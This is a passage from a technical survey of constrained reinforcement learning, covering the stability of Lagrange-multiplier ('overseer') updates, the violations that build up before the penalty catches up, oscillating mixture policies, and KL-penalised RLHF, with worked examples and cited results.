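The stability limit α < h assumes that both sides update at once, each using the other's old value. Suppose instead that the learner moves first and the overseer then measures the new x:

λ ← λ + α(x_new − d)

Each step now multiplies the size of the swings by √(1 − ηh), whatever α is. The pair stays stable up to α = 4/η − 2h, which is 38 in the example instead of 1. At α = 1.2, the swings shrink by about 5% a step instead of growing by 1%. The order of the updates doesn't matter, as long as the second side uses the first one's new value.

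With no curvature, alternating updates keep the oscillations bounded but don't shrink them. When both sides have curvature, Zhang and colleagues show that alternating updates converge faster than simultaneous ones. Near the solution, the number of steps they need is proportional to the condition number κ (the largest curvature in the problem divided by the smallest), while simultaneous updates need a number proportional to κ². For κ = 100, that could be a hundredfold difference. Alternating updates are faster because they can use larger steps, which would make simultaneous updates spiral outwards.

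Most of these results are for problems without limits on the variables, but λ has a lower limit. *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (Nan, Iyengar and colleagues, 2025) gave the first proof that alternating updates also help in problems with such limits. Its numerical search for worst cases suggests that the error after T steps falls like 1/T with alternating updates and only like 1/√T with simultaneous ones.

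Alternating the updates stops an overseer that is too fast from making the run diverge, but it does little to reduce oscillation. In the example, the largest α without any overshoot rises only from 0.025 to 0.026. At α = 1.2, λ still peaks at 2.9, more than three times its correct value.

### What a faster overseer gains

A designer might accept the swings, because a faster overseer keeps the cost closer to its limit. Suppose the worked example has settled at x = 0.2 and λ = 0.8, and the learner then finds a more profitable way to run up cost. The 1 in its update becomes 1.5, and the right multiplier jumps to 1.3. With simultaneous updates, the outcome depends on α as follows:

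| Overseer's step α | Largest excess of x over the limit | Overshoot of λ past 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.38, at step 20 | none |
| 0.4 | 0.21, at step 7 | 0.31 |
| 0.8 | 0.17, at step 5 | 0.45 |

The faster overseer reduces the swings in behaviour but enlarges those in the penalty. While the pair oscillates with little damping, the swings in λ are about √(α/η) times as large as those in x, so quadrupling α roughly doubles that ratio. Raising α from 0.025 to 0.4 removes almost half of the excess cost, but doubling it to 0.8 removes only about another fifth, because the learner takes time to respond even to a perfectly chosen penalty.

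Past the ringing threshold, a faster overseer doesn't make the pair settle sooner. Under the differential equation, oscillations always decay at the rate ηh/2, which depends only on the learner. With simultaneous updates, the decay rate falls as α rises, and at α = 0.8 the oscillations shrink by only 1% per step.

Fast overseers are also sensitive to periodic outside changes. If the cost limit in the example rises and falls by 0.05 every 31 steps, which matches the natural period at α = 0.4, the right multiplier moves by 0.05 in each direction, but λ moves by about 0.36. At α = 0.025, λ moves by less than 0.01. Baelde proves more generally that in a pair that oscillates, the worst-case swing of the multiplier grows in proportion to the timescale ratio once that ratio is above about 1.

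Evidence from deep reinforcement learning is less clear. When Stooke and colleagues raised the overseer's step size over a series of runs, the oscillations in cost shrank and eventually vanished. Baelde calls this an unresolved puzzle and suggests that the pace of policy improvement caused the disturbance, and that a faster overseer would have moved the pair's natural frequency away from that pace. Part of the conflict may also be only apparent, since those plots track the cost and the theorem concerns the multiplier. In the worked example, a larger α makes the cost swing less but the multiplier swing more.

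Common software seems to favour a fast multiplier. Baelde compared the default step sizes in three widely used code libraries for safe reinforcement learning and found the multiplier's to be 117 to 167 times the policy's. The convergence proofs require the multiplier's step size to be the smaller of the two. As with OmniSafe's settings in the first section, the real ratios are lower than the step sizes suggest, and Baelde treats these numbers as upper bounds. Step sizes can also understate the ratio. In one of Baelde's test agents, they had a ratio of 33, but the ratio calculated from the agent's actual response was 58.

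Experiments with that agent tested another way a fast overseer can start oscillations. A learner usually estimates its effect on cost with a critic trained on past data, while the overseer uses the latest measured cost. If the true effect of an action on cost varies rhythmically, as the effect of an advertising bid does between night and evening, the overseer's signal follows the rhythm but the critic's doesn't. This mismatch can add energy to the pair's oscillations, much as a child pumps a swing, and the effect is strongest when the rhythm has twice the pair's natural frequency. In a simple task with one decision per episode, where the effect on cost varied by 40%, the multiplier locked into a large oscillation in all ten runs at a timescale ratio of 100 and in none of ten at a ratio of 10. When the critic also received the phase of the rhythm, none of 75 runs locked. The locked runs still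 met the cost limit on average, but reward fell from 0.248 to 0.227.

### Rare visits and late measurements

An overseer that updates rarely avoids most of this, because the learner has stopped moving by the next update and so isn't carried past the limit. If the learner settles fully between updates, the overseer always measures x = (1 − λ)/h, and each update multiplies the error in λ by 1 − α/h.

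Raising the penalty λ by 1 lowers the cost by 1/h once the learner has settled, which lowers the next adjustment of λ by α/h. This factor, α/h, is called the loop gain. With a gain of up to 1, λ approaches its correct value from one side. Between 1 and 2, λ overshoots that value with every adjustment but lands closer each time. At exactly 2, λ oscillates forever without getting closer, and above 2 the oscillations grow. The learner and penalty are therefore stable together only if α/h < 2.

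The step size that diverged under simultaneous updates, α = 1.2, works well on this schedule. Starting from zero, λ goes to 0.96, then 0.77, then 0.81. The learner needs 44 steps to close 99% of its gap after each visit, so λ is within 0.04 of its right value after 44 steps. Updating λ at every step with α = 0.025 takes 81 steps to get that close. But choosing the step size this well requires a fair idea of h, and a step size twice as large would raise the gain to 2.4 and make the run diverge.

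A late measurement lowers the limit. Suppose the overseer acts on the cost from D visits ago. Writing G for the loop gain and e for the error in λ:

e_{k+1} = e_k − G · e_{k−D}

*At Stability's Edge* (Giladi, Nacson and colleagues, 2019) and *PipeMare* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) solved this equation for neural networks trained on several machines with out-of-date gradients. Their result also applies here because dual ascent is gradient descent on the upper bound g(λ), whose curvature in the example is 1/h.

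To find the limit, look for a swing that neither grows nor shrinks. Such a swing turns by a fixed angle φ at each visit, so e_k is proportional to z^k for a complex number z of size 1 and angle φ. Substituting this gives G = z^D(1 − z). The size of 1 − z is 2·sin(φ/2), and the right-hand side is a positive real number when φ = π/(2D + 1). The pair is therefore stable only if:

G < 2·sin(π/(4D + 2))

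| Delay D, in visits | Gain at which swings stop shrinking | Largest gain without overshoot | Period at the stability limit, in visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 10 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.067 | 22 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.035 | 42 |

The longer the overseer's delay, the smaller its gain must therefore be, and for long delays the gain has to fall in inverse proportion to the delay. The largest gain that avoids overshoot altogether is about a quarter of the largest that avoids divergence. In continuous time, *Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Staleness* (2024) gives the limit on the product of delay and gain as π/2 (about 1.57) for avoiding divergence and 1/e (about 0.37) for avoiding overshoot. The toy car in the first section had a gain of 0.5 and a delay of one round, so its fine overshot but settled.

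Short delays aren't always harmful. At a gain of 0.25, an overseer using fresh measurements still has 24% of its initial error after five visits, while one using measurements from the previous visit has 11%. Here the delay compensates for a gain that is too low.

Experiments with delayed learners support the bound. Yang and colleagues simulated a problem with a curvature of 1 and a delay of 10, for which the bound is 0.15. With a step size of 0.2, the simulation quickly diverged. Giladi and colleagues trained an image classifier to a steady state, introduced a delay, and found the largest step size that kept it there. The inverse of that step size rose linearly with the delay, as the formula predicts. We should not expect the bound to be as precise for an overseer, because it also assumes that the learner settles between visits.

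If the overseer instead updates at every step using a measurement T steps old, the friction in the oscillator falls from ηh to about η(h − αT), so the pair becomes unstable at roughly α = h/T. In the example, the exact limit on α is 1 for a measurement one step old, 0.51 for two steps and 0.11 for ten. Simultaneous updating is the one-step case, because the overseer uses the x from before the learner's latest move, and this delay lowers the limit from 38 to 1.

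Averaging has a similar drawback, because the last ten measurements are on average 4.5 steps older than the newest one. For the test agent described above, Baelde calculated that a ten-step average cut the damping almost in half, from 0.063 to 0.034 on a scale where oscillation stops at 1. About 81% of a swing would remain after one full cycle, instead of 67%.

### How much separation is enough

The worked example has one learner parameter and a linear constraint. For smooth problems in general, Fiez and Ratliff (2020), in *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria*, proved that a finite speed ratio is enough for convergence near a strict local minmax equilibrium. Earlier theory covered only equal speeds and the limit of an infinite speed ratio.

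The setting has two players with one shared objective, which a slow leader lowers and a fast follower raises. In penalty training, the overseer is the leader and the learner is the follower, since the learner maximises the Lagrangian and the overseer minimises it. The ratio τ is the follower's step size divided by the leader's, so a larger τ means a relatively slower overseer.

The right kind of solution is a strict local minmax point, where the learner is at a strict local peak given the penalty, and the overseer is at a strict local minimum of the value that results after the learner responds. Fiez and Ratliff show that there is a finite τ* above which the pair is stable at a point if and only if it is a strict local minmax point. The result holds for the small-step differential equations and extends to actual updates if the step sizes are small enough.

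Suppose each player has one parameter. Let p be the objective's upward curvature in the slow player's parameter with the fast player's parameter fixed, and q its downward curvature in the fast player's parameter. At a strict local minmax point, the pair is stable when p + τq > 0, so τ* is −p/q if p is negative and zero otherwise. For larger problems, Fiez and Ratliff use the second derivatives at the solution to build a matrix whose positive real eigenvalues are the values of τ where the pair crosses between stability and instability. τ* is the largest of these eigenvalues, or zero if there are none. In their example with two parameters per player, the pair is unstable at equal speeds and stable for every τ above 2.

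For an ordinary multiplier, the Lagrangian is linear in λ, so this calculation gives p = 0 and τ* = 0. With small enough steps, any speed ratio is therefore stable near a strict peak, as Platt and Barr's energy argument also implies. The ratio then affects how much the learner and multiplier oscillate, while divergence comes from finite step sizes and outdated measurements. τ* can be positive when the overseer adjusts something more complex than a weight, such as the parameters of a network that scores the learner's behaviour.

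At equal speeds, the two sides can also converge to a point that is optimal for neither. Fiez and Ratliff prove that every such point becomes unstable once the separation τ is large enough, and give an example in which this happens at τ = 2.

Computing τ* requires the second derivatives at the solution, which nobody has before training. *On Convergence of Gradient Descent Ascent* (Li, Farnia and colleagues, 2022) gives a rule of thumb based on the condition number κ, the steepest local curvature divided by the gentlest curvature of the fast player's objective. A ratio of 2κ always suffices near a strict local minmax point, but for some problems no ratio up to κ works at any step size. One is −y²/2 + 100xy − 50x², where y is the fast player and κ is 100. Here p = −100 and q = 1, so the one-line formula also gives 100. An earlier guarantee required a ratio of order κ², or about 10,000 here.

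This is a worst case, and many problems are easier. The same researchers used equal step sizes to train image generators against a second network that learned to tell generated images from real ones, and got good images. Separating the speeds more than necessary can also slow learning. Once the ratio exceeds 2κ, their bound on the number of steps grows in proportion to it, so an overseer ten times slower than it needs to be may take about ten times as long to find the right penalty.

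## Violations that build up before the penalty catches up

Under dual ascent, λ can rise only while the cost is above its limit, so a λ that starts too low can reach the right value only if the learner violates that limit. A short calculation gives the total violation for any learner.

### The accounting identity

Let v_k = J_C(θ_k) − d be the excess cost at update k. Without the floor at zero, dual ascent is λ_{k+1} = λ_k + αv_k. When we add up T updates, the intermediate values of λ cancel:

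v_0 + v_1 + … + v_{T−1} = (λ_T − λ_0) / α

Angelopoulos, Jordan and Tibshirani (2025), in *Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning*, prove this identity for gradient descent with any constant step size. This includes dual ascent, which is gradient descent on the Lagrangian with respect to λ. Their proof takes two lines and allows arbitrary gradients. The identity therefore holds for any learner, even one that acts at random, because λ is only a running total of the excesses, multiplied by α.

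The floor can only make λ higher than this running total, so λ_{k+1} ≥ λ_k + αv_k, and the identity becomes an upper bound:

v_0 + v_1 + … + v_{T−1} ≤ (λ_T − λ_0) / α

*Online Convex Optimization with Time-Varying Constraints* (2017) uses the same step to bound violations by the length of a "virtual queue", a running total that can't go below zero.

In the worked example from the previous section, λ has to climb from 0 to 0.8. The excesses therefore add up to 0.8/0.025 = 32 with the slow overseer and 0.8/0.4 = 2 with the fast one. A faster learner would spread the 32 differently over time but couldn't reduce it. Stooke and colleagues point out that the slow multiplier assumed in convergence proofs implies many policy updates over the limit before the penalty takes full effect, and the identity gives the total excess over those updates.

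The sum includes only the costs that the overseer measures. In the toy car example, the fine has to reach 6 with α = 0.5, so the measured excesses add up to 12. If each round is a thousand trips, that means 12 excess collisions. An overseer that acts every third round also measures a total of 12, but the car drives three rounds for each measurement, so it has 36 excess collisions.

When the step size for λ shrinks as b_k = 1/k, raising λ by one unit takes a total excess of about 100 around update 100 and about 10,000 around update 10,000.

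### What changes the total

Starting λ at a higher value reduces the net total. If λ starts at 0.8 in the worked example, the net total is zero, but the learner still starts at x = 1 and needs time to respond. With α = 0.025, the excesses add up to about 6 over the first 19 updates, which raises λ to 0.95. The cost then stays below the limit until the shortfalls also add up to about 6.

But a multiplier that starts too high keeps the learner from exploring actions with high reward, as *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning* (2024) points out.

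The total excess rises again whenever the learner finds a new way to earn reward at a cost. If the right multiplier jumps from 0.8 to 1.3, the total grows by 0.5/α, which is 20 for the slow overseer and 1.25 for the fast one. If the right multiplier rises steadily by r per update, λ can rise as fast only if the cost stays r/α above the limit. With r = 0.001 and α = 0.025, the cost in the example would stay at 0.24 instead of 0.2 while the drift lasts. A cost limit that tightens steadily has a similar effect.

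More generally, Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the average excess tends to zero exactly when λ grows more slowly than the number of updates. The identity holds for every learner, even one that ignores the penalty and so drives λ up forever, but it implies that the average excess tends to zero only if something keeps λ growing that slowly.

Violations can build up even when the learner performs well over the whole run. Regret is the total reward a learner loses compared with the best fixed choice in hindsight, and a "no-regret" learner's average regret per round tends to zero. *No-Regret is not enough! Bandits with General Constraints through Adaptive Regret Minimization* (2024) gives simple cases in which the learner and overseer both have no regret, yet violations don't stay small. *Online Learning under Budget and ROI Constraints via Weak Adaptivity* (2023) makes the stronger assumption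 that the learner has low regret over every stretch of the run, and proves that λ then never exceeds 2 divided by the slack of a safe policy, which is the margin by which that policy stays under the limit. If λ rose higher, the learner could switch to the safe policy, which would bring λ down.

Many algorithms cap λ, which invalidates the bound. Once λ reaches the cap, further violations no longer raise it, so λ stops tracking the total excess. With a cap of 0.7 in the worked example, the cost settles at 0.3, and every later update adds 0.1 to the total excess while λ stays at 0.7.

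The cap therefore has to be above the right multiplier λ*. A safe policy with slack s and reward R_safe scores R_safe + λs on the Lagrangian. At λ*, the highest possible score equals the best reward within the limit, R_best, so:

λ* ≤ (R_best − R_safe) / s

In the example, the policy x = 0 earns no reward and has a slack of 0.2, while the best reward within the limit is 0.18. The right multiplier is therefore at most 0.18/0.2 = 0.9, and it is actually 0.8. *Online Resource Allocation With General Constraints* (2026) notes that setting such a cap is difficult in practice because it requires knowing the slack.

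### A penalty that stays too high

The same running total delays the fall of λ after a long violation. Control engineers call this integral windup and have standard safeguards against it. The problem is especially severe when limits are tight, as *Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian* (Peng, Duan and colleagues, 2021) explains. If a policy must be safe with a probability of 99.9%, an unsafe policy can miss the target by a wide margin, but even a perfect one exceeds it by only 0.1 percentage points. At a step size of 1, λ can therefore rise quickly but fall by at most 0.001 per update.

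Suppose a robot may fall in at most 1% of its episodes. For the first 20 updates it is still learning to walk and falls in half of its episodes, whatever the penalty. Suppose also that the right value of the multiplier λ is 1, that the robot never falls while λ is above 1, and that the multiplier's step size α is 1.

| Update | Episodes with a fall | Next change in λ | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | +0.49 | 0 |
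| 10 | 50% | +0.49 | 4.9 |
| 20 | 0% | −0.01 | 9.8 |
| 200 | 0% | −0.01 | 8.0 |
| 500 | 0% | −0.01 | 5.0 |
| 900 | 1% | 0 | 1.0 |

After 20 bad updates, the robot is over-penalised for 880. With a limit of 0.1%, λ would take 8,980 updates to come down.

Meanwhile, reward has little influence on the learner's updates. Stooke and colleagues divide the learner's objective by 1 + λ to keep the size of its updates steady, which gives reward a weight of 1/(1 + λ). That weight would be 50% at the right multiplier, λ = 1, but is only 9% at λ = 9.8. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) describes the same cause, a tight limit combined with an unsafe starting policy.

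### Net and gross violation

By update 900, the robot has fallen in 1.1% of its episodes overall, which is close to the limit, but it fell in half of its episodes during the first 20 updates. The net violation, which is the sum of all the excesses, including negative ones, is 1.0. The gross violation, which includes only the positive ones, is 9.8. The accounting identity limits only the net violation.

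The apparent benefit of a fast overseer also depends on whether we measure net or gross violation. In the worked example, the slow overseer never lets the cost fall below the limit, so its net and gross violations are both 32. The fast overseer, with α = 0.4, has a net violation of 2, but the cost swings around the limit, so its gross violation is about 9.9. It therefore reduces the net violation by a factor of 16 and the gross violation by a factor of about three.

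At α = 1.2, λ keeps swinging between 0 and about 1.7. Each rise requires about 1.4 (1.7/1.2) of gross violation, so the gross total grows without limit. But the net total never exceeds 3.1 (3.72/1.2), because λ never exceeds 3.72.

Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, call this offsetting "error cancellations". Whether offsetting is acceptable depends on the harm. If a company limits a model's average answer length to control its computing bill, short answers offset long ones because the bill depends on the total. An advertising budget works the same way. But a day without injuries doesn't undo an injury from the day before. Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, give the example of automated anaesthesia, where a few severe breaches of a threshold can cause irreversible harm.

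Safe answers can also cancel out unsafe ones within a single batch. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes a language model that gives one answer with a cost of −10 and another with a cost of 5, where anything above zero is unsafe. The average is −2.5, so the model meets an average limit of zero although half its answers are unsafe. The paper's method raises λ by the average of the positive costs alone. λ then accumulates violations with no offset from safe answers, but it can never fall, so the method caps it.

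### Regret bounds without cancellation

Guarantees on net violation are comparatively easy to get. If λ never exceeds some value B, and training lasts K episodes with α = 1/√K, the identity caps the net violation at B√K. The average per episode tends to zero as K grows, even if the learner breaks the limit in every second episode.

A gross guarantee must limit the sum of the positive excesses. Researchers usually pair it with a gross measure of regret, which compares each episode's reward with that of the best policy within the limit and ignores episodes that beat it. Otherwise, the extra reward from unsafe episodes could offset low reward in safe ones. Efroni and colleagues proved gross bounds of order √K for methods that solve a linear program in every episode, which takes a lot of computation when there are many states. For multiplier methods, they could prove only net bounds and left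 open whether gross bounds were possible.

Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023), in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, gave a partial answer with an algorithm called OptAug-CMDP. It first runs a policy already known to be safe, to gather data about the environment. In each later episode k, it estimates rewards and costs optimistically and picks a policy that nearly maximises:

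J_R − (1/2α_k) · max(0, λ_k + α_k (J_C − d))²

When the bracket is positive, this adds a penalty on the squared violation to the usual penalty, much like Platt and Barr's remedy for oscillation. Dual ascent then updates λ. The proof applies the accounting identity to one episode at a time. In the estimated environment, the excess in episode k is at most (λ_{k+1} − λ_k)/α_k, and therefore at most λ_{k+1}/α_k. The second bound is never negative, so it also limits the positive part of the excess.

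The step size α_k grows like k^2.5, the reverse of a two-timescale schedule. This works because the algorithm optimises the policy almost completely before each change in λ. Since λ grows at most in proportion to k, the excess shrinks at least as fast as k^−1.5. Errors in estimating the environment add up to order √K, so the gross bounds on regret and violation are both of order √K.

The guarantee requires the designer to already have a safe policy and know at least a lower bound on its slack. The computation is also heavy, since the paper's bound on the number of planning problems to solve in episode k grows like k^5.

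Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, removed the need for a known safe policy and made each episode much cheaper. Their algorithm makes one update to the policy and one to λ per episode, with the same step size for both. To damp the oscillations, it rewards the policy for randomness and makes λ leak:

λ ← (1 − ατ) λ + α (J_C − d), kept between 0 and a cap

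The strength τ gives both sides the curvature that the plain method lacks. But the leak also changes where the method settles, because λ stops changing only when the excess equals τλ. With τ = 0.1, the cost in the worked example would settle at 0.27 instead of 0.2, even without the reward for randomness. The proof therefore uses a smaller τ for longer runs, proportional to K^(−1/7).

This was the first primal-dual algorithm, meaning one that updates policy and multiplier together, with a proven gross bound that grows more slowly than K. The bound grows as K^0.93 for both regret and violation, so halving the bound on the average violation takes about 20,000 times as many episodes, compared with four times at a rate of √K. In simulations with five states and five actions, the plain method kept breaking the limit, while the new one settled. Changing the plain method's step size made its oscillations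 faster or slower but not smaller. The researchers chose the settings by experiment because those from the proof would have needed many episodes to show a benefit.

Later algorithms improved the rates. Stradi, Marchesi and Castiglioni (2024), in *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization*, reached √K with an efficient method. Zuo and colleagues kept gross violation nearly constant by tightening the cost limit with a safety margin that shrinks over time. A large early margin could offset later violations in a net bound, but a gross bound requires the margin to cover the learner's error in almost every episode, so the margin must shrink no faster than that error.

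| Algorithm | Gross regret | Gross violation | Needs a known safe policy | Proof covers the last iterate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues, 2023 | √K | √K | yes | no |
| Müller and colleagues, 2024 | K^0.93 | K^0.93 | no | yes |
| Stradi and colleagues | √K | √K | no | no |
| Zuo and colleagues | K^(5/6) | nearly constant | no | yes |

The rates leave out logarithmic factors. The two algorithms whose proofs cover the last iterate don't need to be given a safe policy, but they use the slack of a safe policy to set the cap on λ. None of the four guarantees safety in every episode. Müller and colleagues explain in the 2024 paper that, without further information, a learner in an unknown environment has to try an action to find out that it is unsafe.

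These proofs cover environments with a limited number of states and actions, not neural network policies. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) tested a related method on a simulated quadrotor drone. That method ended with a gross regret of 57, compared with 94 for a primal-dual method, and its gross violation was also lower. The primal-dual method had lower regret early on, but only while it was exceeding its budget.

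## Learners whose behaviour jumps as the penalty moves

Slowing the overseer works when a small change in the penalty λ causes a small change in the behaviour the learner settles into. Some learners instead jump from one behaviour to another when λ passes a critical value. The penalty can then keep crossing that value, making the learner switch back and forth between the two behaviours, however slowly λ moves.

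### When the best policy is a mixture

Suppose a learner can choose between two policies. Policy A earns a reward of 10 at a cost of 4, policy B earns 6 at no cost, and the cost limit is 1. A breaks the limit, and B earns less reward than the limit allows. The best solution is to play A a quarter of the time and B the rest, which gives an average cost of 1 and an average reward of 7.

The Lagrangian is 10 − 3λ for A and 6 + λ for B. These are equal at λ = 1, so a settled learner plays A when λ is below 1 and B when it is above. Each update under A raises λ by 3α, and each update under B lowers it by α. With α = 0.08, λ climbs from 0 to 0.96 in four updates and then enters a cycle in which one update under A raises it to 1.20 and three under B bring it back to 0.96. The learner plays A in one round out of four, so the average cost is 1, but the policy is wrong in every round.

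A smaller α doesn't fix this. λ swings over a range of 3α, so cutting α to 0.008 shrinks the swing from 0.24 to 0.024, but the cost still jumps between 4 and 0. Fixing λ at exactly 1 doesn't work either. The upper bound g(1) is 7, the best reward available within the limit, as expected from the theory in the first section, so 1 is the right penalty. But every mixture of A and B also scores 7 at that penalty, so the learner has no reason to play A 25% of the time rather than 90%.

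If p is the probability of playing A, the Lagrangian is 6 + λ + 4p(1 − λ). This is linear in p, so it has no curvature to damp the interaction between the learner and the penalty. As λ rises past 1, the learner's settled response jumps from p = 1 to p = 0, which violates the Lipschitz condition in the proofs.

The problem also arises outside toy examples. With a fixed penalty, some deterministic policy is always optimal, but under a cost limit the best policy often has to randomise. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes a monitoring task with a base and two regions. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at the base. From the base it can go to either region, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. Choosing between the two options with a fair coin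 at every step solves the task, but no pair of fixed weights on the two regions leads a learner to this policy. If both weights are below 1, the agent spends half its time at the base. If one is above 1 and larger than the other, the agent stays in that region for ever. If both are exactly 1, all policies score the same.

### Average and last-iterate convergence

The two-policy learner achieves only average-iterate convergence, a term used in *ReLOAD* (Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2023). The average of the policies and multipliers over training approaches the solution, but the current policy and multiplier do not, as last-iterate convergence would require.

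In principle, a developer could deploy the average by storing every policy from training and drawing one at random for each episode. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, object that this takes a lot of memory and that the guarantee covers only the average over the random draws. In the example, a developer who drew one policy and kept it would have a 25% chance of running A permanently, at four times the allowed cost.

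A network with averaged parameters doesn't generally behave like the average of the original policies, so averaging parameters can't replace averaging policies. On a task with two states, Moskovitz and colleagues found that the average converged for a policy stored in a table, but parameter averaging failed with a neural network.

That leaves the last iterate, a single set of weights. Because a language model samples its answers at random, one set of weights could produce the right mixture of A and B, but it is hard to get training to stop there.

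Moskovitz and colleagues observed such jumps in a simulated two-legged robot that had to walk while keeping its height below a limit. Within a single training run, the robot alternated between walking normally, which broke the limit, and lying on the ground, which met it. The average over several runs looked stable because different runs jumped at different times.

The cost limit affects whether jumps appear. In the two-policy example, a limit of 4 would let the learner play A for ever with λ at 0. With a limit of 0, λ would rise past 1 and stay there, because playing B would not make it fall. Moskovitz and colleagues found that the limits in an established set of robot tasks were extreme in this way, which prevented oscillation. Good results on such tasks are weak evidence of how well a method works with limits in the middle of the range.

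### Giving the policy the multiplier as an input

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues accept the switching and make it part of the deployed system. Their method, state augmentation, adds λ to the state that the policy observes. Training samples values of λ at random, and the policy learns the best response to each one. Dual ascent runs only during deployment, updating λ from the costs the system incurs.

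In the two-policy example, the trained policy would already be able to act as either A or B, and λ would determine which. Since λ is a running total of past excesses, the policy switches when that total becomes too large.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the long-run average cost then meets the limit with probability one. The average reward comes within αB²/2 of the best possible, where B bounds how far a single step's cost can be from its limit. The guarantee doesn't cover any single policy along the way, so it holds only while λ keeps updating. In a four-region version of the monitoring task, the agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in the respective regions. All 100 test runs, each 200,000 steps long, met all four requirements.

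State augmentation also removes the learner's lag, because the policy doesn't have to relearn anything when λ changes. For comparison, the researchers trained an ordinary learner on the three-state task with a step size ten times the overseer's. It was still switching policies after more than 380,000 rounds, and it took about 8,000 rounds to change its policy after λ passed 1. During that delay λ kept rising, so the violations lasted longer.

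*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) adds a running record of the constraint, rather than λ, to the state. It adjusts the reward by a bounded amount as that record changes, whereas an earlier method gave an infinitely negative reward once the budget ran out.

The approach is a poor fit for irreversible harms because it lets safe periods offset unsafe ones, and the system still runs the equivalent of policy A a quarter of the time. The operator must also be able to measure the cost after deployment. For a language model, this would mean scoring its answers continuously and changing its behaviour in response.

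### Optimistic updates

ReLOAD aims to make the last iterate converge. Both the learner and the overseer replace their current gradient with an "optimistic" one:

2 × (current gradient) − (previous gradient)

This equals the current gradient plus its latest change, so it is a forecast of the next gradient. Plain updates would spiral outwards when the problem has no curvature, but the added change points inwards and bends the path towards the solution.

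In the two-policy example, suppose the learner adjusts p and the overseer adjusts λ at the same time, each with a step size of 0.025. Near the solution, p = 0.25 and λ = 1, plain updates increase the distance from it by about 0.5% per step. Optimistic updates reduce that distance by about 0.5% per step, halving it roughly every 140 steps, without changing the objective.

Moskovitz and colleagues prove that changing only the overseer and leaving the reinforcement learning algorithm alone isn't enough in general, though it would be simpler. In their simplest test, a pair kept circling the solution when one side used optimistic updates and the other used plain ones.

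With large networks, the previous gradient came from different experience, so subtracting it would mix the change in the policy with the change in the data. ReLOAD therefore keeps a copy of the previous critic and evaluates the old and new critics on the same data. On the height-limited robot, it learned a kneeling walk that made progress while staying under the limit. The researchers also tested it on other tasks, chosen because standard methods oscillated on them. In all of them, ReLOAD ended with a higher average score than its competitors, including one with λ fixed at an estimate of its right value.

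The convergence proof assumes that the learner can directly choose how often it visits each state and takes each action, which makes the problem convex. The proof doesn't cover neural networks. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) also proves last-iterate convergence for an optimistic method that updates the policy and multiplier on the same timescale. Li and colleagues later adapted optimistic updates to language models.

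### How a KL penalty smooths the jump

The KL penalty in RLHF gives the learner the curvature that the two-policy example lacks. For a single prompt, the language model maximises the average of r − λc minus β times its divergence from the reference model, where r and c are the reward and cost of an answer y. If the model can choose its probabilities freely, the settled response has an exact formula, which Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, give in an equivalent form:

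π_λ(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp((r(y) − λc(y)) / β)

Each answer keeps some probability, and a higher λ shifts probability gradually from costly answers to cheaper ones. To find how fast the average cost E[c] falls, differentiate the logarithm of this formula with respect to λ. The logarithm of each answer's probability changes at the rate −(c(y) − E[c])/β. The E[c] term appears because the probabilities must still add up to 1. Multiplying this rate by the answer's cost and averaging over answers gives:

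dE[c]/dλ = −E[c · (c − E[c])] / β = −Var(c) / β

The average cost therefore responds most strongly to λ when the model's answers differ widely in cost. Huang and colleagues give the corresponding result for many prompts, which uses the variance in cost within each prompt, averaged over prompts. A prompt whose answers are all equally harmful adds nothing to this average, since the model has no less harmful answer to switch to.

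*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) derives the slope of the upper bound g for such a model, which is the cost budget minus the average cost. Differentiating once more shows that the curvature of g is Var(c)/β. If the model settles between updates to λ, the loop gain is the overseer's step size times this curvature, and the pair is stable near its resting point only if:

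α · Var(c) / β < 2

In the two-policy example, suppose the reference model plays A and B equally often. At the right multiplier, the model plays A with probability 1/4, so the variance of the cost is 4² × 1/4 × 3/4 = 3 and the condition becomes α < 2β/3. The variance is highest, at 4, when the two policies are equally likely, so the multiplier settles from any starting point if α is below β/2.

| KL coefficient β | Right multiplier | Width of the range of λ in which A falls from 90% to 10% | Stability limit on α | Total excess cost as λ climbs from 0, with α = β/2 |
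|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.27 | 1.10 | 0.67 | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.067 | 21 |
| 0.01 | 1.003 | 0.011 | 0.0067 | 201 |

A weaker KL penalty requires a smaller step size α for the multiplier λ. A developer who cuts β tenfold to let the model move further from its reference may therefore destabilise a multiplier that worked before. Cutting α tenfold as well restores stability, but by the accounting identity in the previous section, it then takes about ten times as much total violation for λ to reach nearly the same value.

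Nobody knows the variance at the solution before training, but its largest possible value gives a cautious bound on α. If the highest and lowest possible costs differ by C, the variance is at most C²/4, so any α below 8β/C² is safe under the same assumptions. For C = 4, this bound is again β/2.

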